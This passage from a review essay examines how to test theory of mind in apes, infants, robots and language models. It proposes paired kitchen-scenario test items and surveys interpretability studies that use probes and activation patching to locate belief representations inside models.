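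Apes that had experienced the opaque screen spent more time looking at the first box, where the actor had last seen the object. The other group showed no clear preference, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.033). But only 30 of the 47 apes looked at either box, and the two groups did not differ in which box they looked at first.

### What the blindfold doesn't settle

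The original rule cannot explain the results, because both groups saw the actor watch the object go into the same box. But as Kano and colleagues acknowledge, a more complicated rule could. An ape might learn that a certain screen blocks the line between an eye and an object, then expect people to search where they last had a clear line to the object. It could follow this rule without attributing any experience of seeing to them. Defenders of the test reply that the ape still has to learn something from its own case and apply it to another individual, which is a large part of what people mean by theory of mind.

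Another explanation is that the apes understand something about minds but don't grasp belief. Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill suggest that people have a simple, fast system that records where someone last encountered an object. This would be enough for the apes' task, but it should fail when someone is wrong about what an object is. Suppose Ben takes Anna's mug from the shelf, carries it past her and puts it in the drawer, but she sees only its plain side and thinks it is one of his. A system that recorded her last encounter with the mug would predict that she will look for it in the drawer, while one that represented her belief would predict the shelf.

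The infant results also rest on a method whose findings have been hard to replicate. Senju's test builds on a 2007 experiment by Southgate, Senju and Csibra that measures where children look when they anticipate an action. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, by Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), repeated that experiment with 160 two-year-olds and the original materials, and two of the original authors took part. Only about half of the children looked towards the place where the person was about to act, so there was no evidence that they anticipated the action. *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* also reports failures with two- and three-year-olds in the version of the task that Kano and colleagues used with apes.

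These studies didn't repeat the blindfold experiment, and Kano's team had already found a similar effect in apes. But the evidence from infants is weaker than it looked in 2011. In both blindfold experiments, the object had left the scene by the end, so someone who had seen everything had no particular place to search. The see-through group was expected to show no preference, which is also what confused or bored subjects would show. The test would be more convincing if each group were expected to look in a different place.

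### A blindfold test for machines

In *A Brain-Inspired Model of Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2020) modelled a humanoid robot's network on brain areas that are active when people think about other minds. The robot learned from its own experience when it could see things and that hidden objects continue to exist. According to the paper, it then passed false-belief tasks adapted from Senju's and Southgate's experiments.

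We can learn little from the robot's success about whether a system would discover this for itself. Zeng and colleagues gave it separate stores for information about itself and about others. The part that learned about the robot's own view also computed what others could see, and another part suppressed the robot's own view when the two conflicted. So they built in the step from one's own experience to somebody else's, which the experiment is supposed to reveal in infants and apes.

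A more informative test would use a general-purpose system without such parts. Suppose a household robot with a camera tries on an unfamiliar hood. The hood always looks the same from outside, but it blocks the camera in half the runs and is see-through in the other half. The robot has no data on how anyone behaves after wearing the hood. It then watches Anna wear it while Ben moves her mug from the shelf to the cabinet. If the robot applies its own experience to her, it should expect her to look for the mug on the shelf when the hood is opaque and in the cabinet when it is see-through. Each version has its own correct answer, unlike in the infant and ape experiments.

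Such a test is harder to design for a language model. Liu and colleagues point out that most existing tests use static text, so the system has no experience of its own to draw on. A researcher could put the model in a text game and stop describing the room whenever its character wears the hood. But to a language model, "you can see nothing" is just another sentence about the hood. The test would still show whether the model can apply a new fact about its own character to Anna, though that is a weaker result than the one Heyes had in mind.

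The revised rule about clear lines of sight could explain success here too. Researchers can test this by changing what the hood does. The hood might block light but not sound, or only blur Anna's view, so that she sees Ben at the cabinet but not what he put there. The rule would need a new clause for each version. Success on many versions wouldn't prove that the system represents beliefs, but each success would make a rule a less plausible explanation.

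### A small battery from the kitchen

The same approach can produce a test for each of the three abilities and one for false beliefs. Each item has two versions that differ in one detail. A simple behaviour rule gives the same answer to both, while a mental model gives different answers.

**False belief.** Ben moves Anna's mug from the shelf to the cabinet while she looks out of the window. In the first version, it is daytime and she sees only the street. In the control, it is dark outside and she watches Ben's reflection in the glass. Where will she look for her mug in each version?

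**Counterfactual reasoning.** Ben moves the mug from the shelf, which also holds the plates, to the cabinet without Anna seeing. Anna later walks to the shelf. In the first version, she looks behind the plates and frowns. In the control, she takes down a plate and goes to get some biscuits. The agent is then asked where Anna would have gone first if she had seen Ben put the mug in the drawer instead. The answer is the drawer in the first version, because she was looking for the mug, but still the shelf in the control, because she wanted a plate.

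A test of semantic understanding can place the same question in two situations. Suppose Ben has promised to stop using Anna's mug. In the first version, she finds him drinking from it and asks, "Is that my mug?" In the control, she has been looking for it all morning and asks the same question when Ben pulls a mug out from behind the sofa. The agent has to say which reply Anna would want in each version, "Sorry, I'll wash it" or "Yes, here you are."

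**Active interaction.** Anna is walking towards a cabinet that she knows contains a mug and biscuits. A robot can fetch her either the mug or the biscuits, or ask her a question first for a small penalty. In the first version, the robot knows nothing more. In the control, Anna has just said that she is making tea. What should the robot do in each case?

| Item | Behaviour rule, both versions | Mental model, first version | Mental model, control | Shortcut to exclude |
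|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Shelf: people return to where they left a thing | Shelf | Cabinet | Mugs are usually kept on shelves |
| Counterfactual reasoning | Drawer: people go where they last saw the mug | Drawer | Shelf | Repeating the last place mentioned |
| Semantic understanding | "Yes, here you are": a question calls for an answer | "Sorry, I'll wash it" | "Yes, here you are" | Apologising whenever the story mentions a promise |
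| Active interaction | Ask: it is polite to check | Ask which one she wants | Fetch the mug | Always asking, or asking something too vague to help |

The test items also need to guard against shortcuts. Hu and colleagues describe a story in which somebody moves a fork from the kitchen to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that the fork's owner will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually there. The story about Anna's mug has the same problem, so in half of the false-belief stories the mug should start in the cabinet and end up on the shelf. The counterfactual question should sometimes mention the drawer early and another place last. Both versions of the semantic item already include the promise, so a model can't work out the answer from the promise alone. In the interactive item, the robot should lose points for needless questions and get credit for a question only if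 it then uses the answer.

A system should get a point only if it answers both versions of a question correctly. A rule that always answers "shelf" gets half of the individual false-belief questions right but none of the pairs. Guessing at random among three places gets a third of the questions right but only one pair in nine.

Each item also needs many variations, because a system could easily pass a single pair by using a slightly better rule, such as "people notice things reflected in dark windows". For example, Anna could learn about the move from a text message, a noise or a wet ring on the cabinet shelf. Alongside the battery, each area would need longer tests, such as the persuasion games for active interaction, the programs with hidden numbers for counterfactuals and the television dialogue for implied meanings.

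### Memorised items and guessable answers

Publishing a test makes it less useful. Hu and colleagues are particularly concerned about "training away", in which a developer updates a model on the examples it failed. They compare this to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table. Each time the program fails, someone adds the missing entry, so its score keeps rising without it ever learning to multiply.

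Writing new questions doesn't fully solve this when a model is available only through a company's servers, because the company may train later versions on the questions researchers send. An improvement between two tests could then come from better reasoning or from having seen the test. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend using models that researchers can download and keep unchanged. Many of the strongest systems can't be downloaded, so researchers testing them have to rely on newly generated stories and treat later improvements with some suspicion.

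Generated stories can become familiar too. A model is unlikely to have seen a particular StorySim story before, but if it were trained on thousands of them, it could learn where the answer usually appears. The kitchen battery would have the same weakness if it always used a mug, a shelf and a cabinet. Tests need to vary the order of events and how each character learns things, as well as the names.

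Models can answer some questions without reading the story. In Fei and Zhao's test, language models that saw only the six options scored nearly twice as high as chance. The correct option may have sounded more considerate than the others. Researchers can find such questions by giving a model the options alone, then rewrite any that it answers too well.

The wording of a story can also push a model towards the wrong answer. In one altered false-belief item that Hu and colleagues discuss, a hard drive containing audio files is "confusingly" labelled "video files". An engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label, so she should believe that the drive contains audio. But the word "confusingly" suggests that somebody will be confused. People normally mention things because they matter, so a model that is good at picking up hints may do worse here. The same could be true of SimpleToM, where half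 of each story describes a danger that the main character doesn't know about.

### Failing to have an ability and failing to use it

A system can give a wrong answer because it can't reason about beliefs or because something else got in the way. Psychologists distinguish between competence and performance for this reason. In the studies that Kano and colleagues review, chimpanzees didn't beg more from a person whose mask they knew to be see-through than from one whose mask was opaque. But when they competed for food, they took account of whether a rival could see through a screen. A researcher who used only the begging test would have concluded that chimpanzees can't take account of what others can see.

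Hu and colleagues warn that altered stories make the same mistake more likely with language models. As models improve, researchers need more complicated stories to make them fail, which also test memory, vocabulary and knowledge of physical objects. A model that fails the transparent-bag story may have overlooked that people can see through the bag. In StorySim, GPT-4 often replied that there wasn't enough information, and R1 sometimes ran out of space while retracing the story. Both count as wrong answers, but neither shows that the model was wrong about what Bob believed.

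A short series of questions can separate these explanations. In the kitchen story, the researcher first asks whether Anna could see Ben from the window, then where she thinks the mug is, and finally where she will go. If the last answer is wrong, the researcher repeats that question in a fresh conversation and includes the system's earlier answer about Anna's belief.

| What the system gets wrong | Likely problem |
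|---|---|
| What Anna could see | It has misunderstood the story |
| What she believes, but not what she could see | It can't work out beliefs from what people see |
| What she will do, but only without a reminder | It doesn't use what it knows |
| What she will do, even with a reminder | It can't connect beliefs to actions |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's behaviour predictions in SimpleToM fit the third row, since they were nearly perfect after the reminder. So do o1-preview's results in the persuasion game of Moore and colleagues, where it won far more often once it had an explicit choice between asking and telling. But besides supplying a missing step, the reminder indicates that beliefs matter for this question, which the system might never have inferred otherwise.

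How much this distinction matters depends on the purpose of the test. Hu and colleagues suggest that scientists isolate the ability and make everything else in the test as easy as possible. But they accept a stricter standard for systems that could harm the people who use them. Nobody will remind a household robot that Anna doesn't know where her mug is, so a robot that has this knowledge but fails to use it is no better for her than one that lacks it.

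## Evidence from inside the system

Even if a system answers many questions about Anna correctly, it may be using a behaviour rule that happens to fit. Researchers with access to the network can also examine the computation that produced the answers.

A language model represents each token of a text by a long list of numbers called activations. It updates these numbers layer by layer. Components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the model predicts the next word from the activations of the last token. Researchers study this process with two main methods:

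- A **probe** is a small separate classifier that tries to read a variable from the activations. It usually calculates p = σ(w·x + b), where x is the activations, w and b are weights fitted to labelled examples, and σ turns the result into a probability.
- An **activation intervention** changes the activations while the model is running and checks whether the output changes. Researchers can push the activations in some direction, which they call steering, or replace them with activations from a run on a different text, which they call patching.

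### What a successful probe shows

A probe can succeed just because the answer is easy to get from the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a floor, the score that a classifier can reach from simple features of the input, and a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One of Garg's examples is a network trained on the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. A simple probe identified whether each square was black, white or empty with 74% accuracy, compared with 46% expected by chance. But a classifier that used only who had placed each disc, and ignored every flip, reached 80%. A probe for whether each disc belonged to the player or the opponent reached 99%, compared with 81% for a classifier that ignored flips. Only the second probe's score is good evidence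 that the network keeps track of flips.

Even a probe that scores above the floor may find information that the network doesn't use. Anna's footsteps carry information about her weight, but Ben can listen to them without thinking about her weight. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the network's behavior changes.

### What a belief variable should do

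Suppose a model reads the kitchen story and researchers find activations that seem to hold Anna's belief about the mug. They would have good evidence of a mental model if those activations met three conditions:

- **They feed many different predictions.** Changing "shelf" to "cabinet" there should change the model's answers about where Anna will go, what she would tell a guest who asked for the mug, and whether an empty shelf would surprise her.
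- **They change when her evidence changes.** It shouldn't matter whether she learns of the move from a reflection, a message or a noise.
- **They stay the same when only the world changes.** If Ben moves the mug again behind her back, the model should update its real location but not her belief.

A rule that predicts "Anna will walk to the shelf" directly from "Anna was at the window" fails the first condition. Researchers could edit the rule's output, but this wouldn't change the model's prediction of what she will tell a guest.

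### Separate signals for truth and belief

Much of this research starts from *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024). Zhu and colleagues used stories from BigToM. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. The model reads the story and then a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." The researchers trained probes on each attention head of Mistral-7B, a small open model, to predict whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

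Many attention heads revealed whether the statement was true. Most were no better than chance at revealing what Noor believed, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. The paper treats the truth signal as the model's own belief, although it may just be a record of what is true in the story.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads in the direction that meant "Noor believes this, but it is false". The table gives the percentage of correct answers to questions about beliefs before and after steering. The last column counts a story only if the model answered both versions correctly.

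| Model | Character's belief is true | Character's belief is false | Both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 → 85 | 33 → 66 | 31 → 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73 → 63 | 47 → 74 | 37 → 38 |

Steering in a random direction made little difference, so the chosen direction does affect the answers. Mistral improved at the task itself, but DeepSeek mostly became more likely to treat the character as mistaken, which improved its answers about false beliefs but worsened those about true ones.

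When the belief was false, steering along the same direction also raised accuracy on questions about what the character would do next, from 30% to 40% for Mistral and from 48% to 57% for DeepSeek. This modestly supports the first condition. The evidence on the other two is weaker, because the probes show a correlation with what Noor saw, and steering pushed every story the same way regardless of what she saw. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* also reports follow-up work in which the signal for truth was fairly stable, but the signal for another person's belief shifted with irrelevant changes in wording.

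Researchers have found similar signals in other models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) used probes on the video model LLaVA-Next-Video and found many attention heads that tracked a character's belief in a simple grid world. *Mechanist* (2026) reports separate heads for personal and attributed belief in the Pythia family of language models. Disabling the heads confirmed that they had different roles, and the result also held in OLMo, another open model family.

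### How a model looks up a belief

None of this explains how a model works out what a character believes. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with further results for two other models. In their stories, two characters each fill a container that nobody can see into. Suppose Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model finds the answer in four steps:

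1. **Labelling.** In layers 20–34, the activations for each character and object include an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its type. Carla is the second character and the cup is the second object.
2. **Binding.** By layers 33–38, the activations for "coffee" include copies of the IDs for Carla and the cup, together with an ID that marks coffee as the second drink.
3. **Finding the right drink.** When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their IDs reach the last token. Attention matches them with the copies stored at "coffee" and brings back the ID for "second drink".
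4. **Finding the word.** The last token holds this ID in layers 34–52. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses it to fetch the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 lookbacks because the model goes back to an earlier token for information that became relevant only once the question appeared.

The best evidence comes from patching between two stories. The second story reverses the order of the characters and changes the drinks, so Carla now comes first and fills her cup with tea. Copying the last token's activations from the second story into the first after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", because those activations already contained the word. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made it answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers, the activations held only "first drink", and the first drink in the original story was beer. This result would be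 hard to explain without something like an ordering ID.

Other experiments added sentences about whether one character could see the other. If Bob can't see Carla, the correct answer to a question about what he believes is in her cup is "unknown". Patching in a sentence that said he could see her changed the answer to the drink. The information stayed in that sentence until about layer 23 and reached the question by layer 31. Between those layers, patching only the sentence or only the question had no effect, but patching both changed the answer, which suggests another lookback. Prakash and colleagues couldn't establish exactly what information it retrieves.

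This meets the second condition, at least when the story states who can see whom. The first condition is untested, because every question in these stories is about what a container holds. The basic stories test the third condition only weakly, since an unobserved action leaves Bob ignorant rather than mistaken. According to the paper, the mechanism generalises to BigToM, which does include false beliefs.

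The binding of Carla, cup and coffee records who did what. The model could presumably also use it to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", so it is not specifically a belief. The model may not store Carla's belief before someone asks about it. To test the first condition, researchers would therefore have to edit the records from which the model derives her belief, then ask several different questions about her.

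### Beliefs, paintings and the past

Suppose a model reads that a cup is red but that Anna believes it is blue. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) looks for the part of the model's activations that keeps the two colours apart. It searches for a small set of directions in the activations such that patching only those directions changes the model's answer. The paper studies open models of 7 and 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families.

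The researchers found one part that holds the colour, which they call the value slot. The model uses it both when the text states Anna's belief and when the model has to infer her belief from what she saw. In the base models, directions found with one kind of story kept 74–97% of their usual effect when applied to the other kind. When the researchers changed which of two painters a character had seen, the model's answer about her belief changed in about 99% of cases. Adding a sentence about what she could see almost never changed the answer when the text had stated her belief outright.

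But the slot isn't specific to beliefs. Directions that controlled the answer about Anna's belief had roughly 90% of their usual effect on the answer about the cup's real colour. A different part, the router, sits at the end of the question and selects which of the two colours to report. Steele and colleagues patched in the router from a text about another object in another colour. In every case, the answer switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, not the colour in the other text. So the router carries the instruction to report a belief, but not its content.

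These experiments also show why a probe alone is not enough to establish that a model uses the information the probe finds. In one Qwen model, a probe on the colour token perfectly distinguished believed colours from real ones, but patching the value slot there didn't change which of the two the model reported.

Interventions can mislead too, because a search may find directions that can change the output but the model doesn't normally use. Steele and colleagues checked for this by removing the router's directions during ordinary runs. Accuracy on belief questions fell from 95.6% to zero in OLMo and from 60% to zero in Qwen, while removing random directions made little difference.

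A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), reports that smaller models handle paintings, films, the past and hypothetical situations in much the same way. Directions found with one of these kept 71–89% of their effect when applied to the others. A model may therefore treat "Anna believes the cup is blue" rather like "In the painting, the cup is blue". These models seem to have a general method for keeping two versions of the facts separate, whether or not a belief is involved. This method is useful for modelling minds, but finding it in a network doesn't show that the network understands what beliefs do.

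Another result in the companion paper is relevant to the first condition. The models read a rule that assigned objects to people by colour. One set of directions controlled which colour the model reported, and a separate set controlled the conclusion it drew from the rule. The task did not involve any character's belief, but if beliefs work the same way, editing what the model reports about Anna's belief might leave its prediction of her walk unchanged. That would fit SimpleToM's results, where models often named a belief correctly but then did not use it.

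The main study does well on the second condition and fairly well on the third, since the models rarely gave the real colour when asked about the belief. It doesn't address the first, because every answer was a colour or, in one check, a material. Steele and colleagues note that they didn't test whether models predict actions from beliefs.

### Where nested beliefs go wrong

If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watched the cake's last move together, that event alone is enough to answer "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different events are needed to settle what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on. Only 2.5% of the four-level questions in Hi-ToM need four events, so high scores on that test, including AutoToM's, are weak evidence of deep nesting.

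You et al. wrote new questions that need a separate event for each level. Four leading models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on one-level questions and 20.0% on four-level ones when they answered directly. With extended reasoning, they reached 60.5% on the four-level questions in the prose stories. People answered about 9% of the questions at levels four and five correctly, but they couldn't reread the stories.

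To find out why, the researchers hid individual paragraphs from the attention heads of two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph with the event that settles the full question made the right answer at least 100,000 times less likely. Many wrong answers were correct for a shorter version of the question, such as what Amy thinks instead of what Amy thinks Ben thinks. In 81% of these cases for Gemma and 90% for Qwen, the model relied most on the paragraph that settled the shorter question instead of the full one.

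Patching showed that information about each character travels directly from that character's name to the last token, without passing through the other characters. This looks more like a search with several names at once than like a model of Amy that contains a model of Ben. It also suggests that the models could do better if they only recorded who knew about each event and a short program did the search. With this method, average accuracy on the four-level questions in the prose stories was 70.3%, compared with 48.3% for the best alternative without extended reasoning.

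### Networks trained only on interacting agents

Language models learn from text full of words for mental states, so their internal records could simply reflect how people write. In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) removed this influence by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict two simple programs that respond to each other. Each program has a hidden state that affects what it does next, and the network sees only the programs' outputs.

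The network learned to keep a separate estimate of each program's hidden state, which takes fewer numbers than a joint estimate. If two programs have ten possible states each, two separate estimates take 18 numbers, while a joint estimate takes 99 because it needs a probability for every pair of states. Probes recovered both estimates almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.992. Patching in a new estimate for one program moved the network's prediction about 98% of the way to the correct prediction for that estimate, although this worked less well for some other pairs of programs.

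Training on prediction alone can therefore produce a separate, usable variable for each agent, without an engineer designing it. But these variables are the network's estimates about the programs. The programs have no beliefs about the world that could be false, so the experiment can't test whether a network would represent Anna's mistake.

### What chat models represent about their users

A chatbot that adapts to its user might also hold information about that person internally. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) looked for such information in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. The researchers generated between 2,400 and 4,500 conversations for each of four user attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They trained probes to read these attributes from the model's activations and built a dashboard that shows users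 the model's estimates.

The probes reached 94–98% accuracy, but Garg found that a classifier using only short sequences from the conversation's text reached 92–98%. The simulated users had been written to reveal their attributes, so a probe could add little to what the text already showed. Garg concludes that the probes' scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user.

The dashboard also provides more informative evidence, because people can use it to change the model's estimate of them and so change how it responds. This suggests that the activations affect the answers, but they could still represent a style of conversation rather than a person. One test is for a user who writes like an adult to ask for a bedtime story for a six-year-old. If the activations represent the user, the story should suit a child while the estimate of the user's age stays the same. The estimate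 would fall if the activations only represented writing for a child.

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) compresses what three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters represent about a user into a single vector. Probes could read 13 attributes from this vector almost as well as from the full activations. The paper also steers the models with the vector and compares the result with steering by a random vector. This comparison is essential because, for two of the models, the strongest interventions were about twice the size of a typical activation, and an intervention that large could disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the user.

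Even a reliable record of the dashboard's four attributes would fall far short of a model of the user's mind. The attributes rarely change during a conversation, so they can't show whether the chatbot tracks what the user has just learned. A chatbot could represent Anna's age and education correctly without representing her belief that her mug is on the shelf.

### Looking for goals as well as beliefs

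Most of this evidence comes from short, formulaic stories and fairly small open models. Researchers use open models because they need access to the activations in order to patch them. Larger models may track beliefs differently, especially when they reason at length before answering. The studies of story characters also focus almost entirely on beliefs rather than preferences or intentions.

Beliefs are easier to study than goals because a story can establish what each character believes with one sentence about who saw what. To study goals, researchers could write stories that state a character's goal outright, then check whether the model represents it separately from the character's belief.

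In the kitchen example, researchers could patch the model's representation of Anna's goal from the mug to a biscuit. The model should then predict that she will walk to the cabinet, but its answer about where she thinks the mug is should stay the same. If she already wants the biscuit, patching her belief about the mug should change that answer but not the prediction of where she walks. Testing for an intention would require a longer story, in which she finds the shelf empty and the model has to predict whether she keeps looking.
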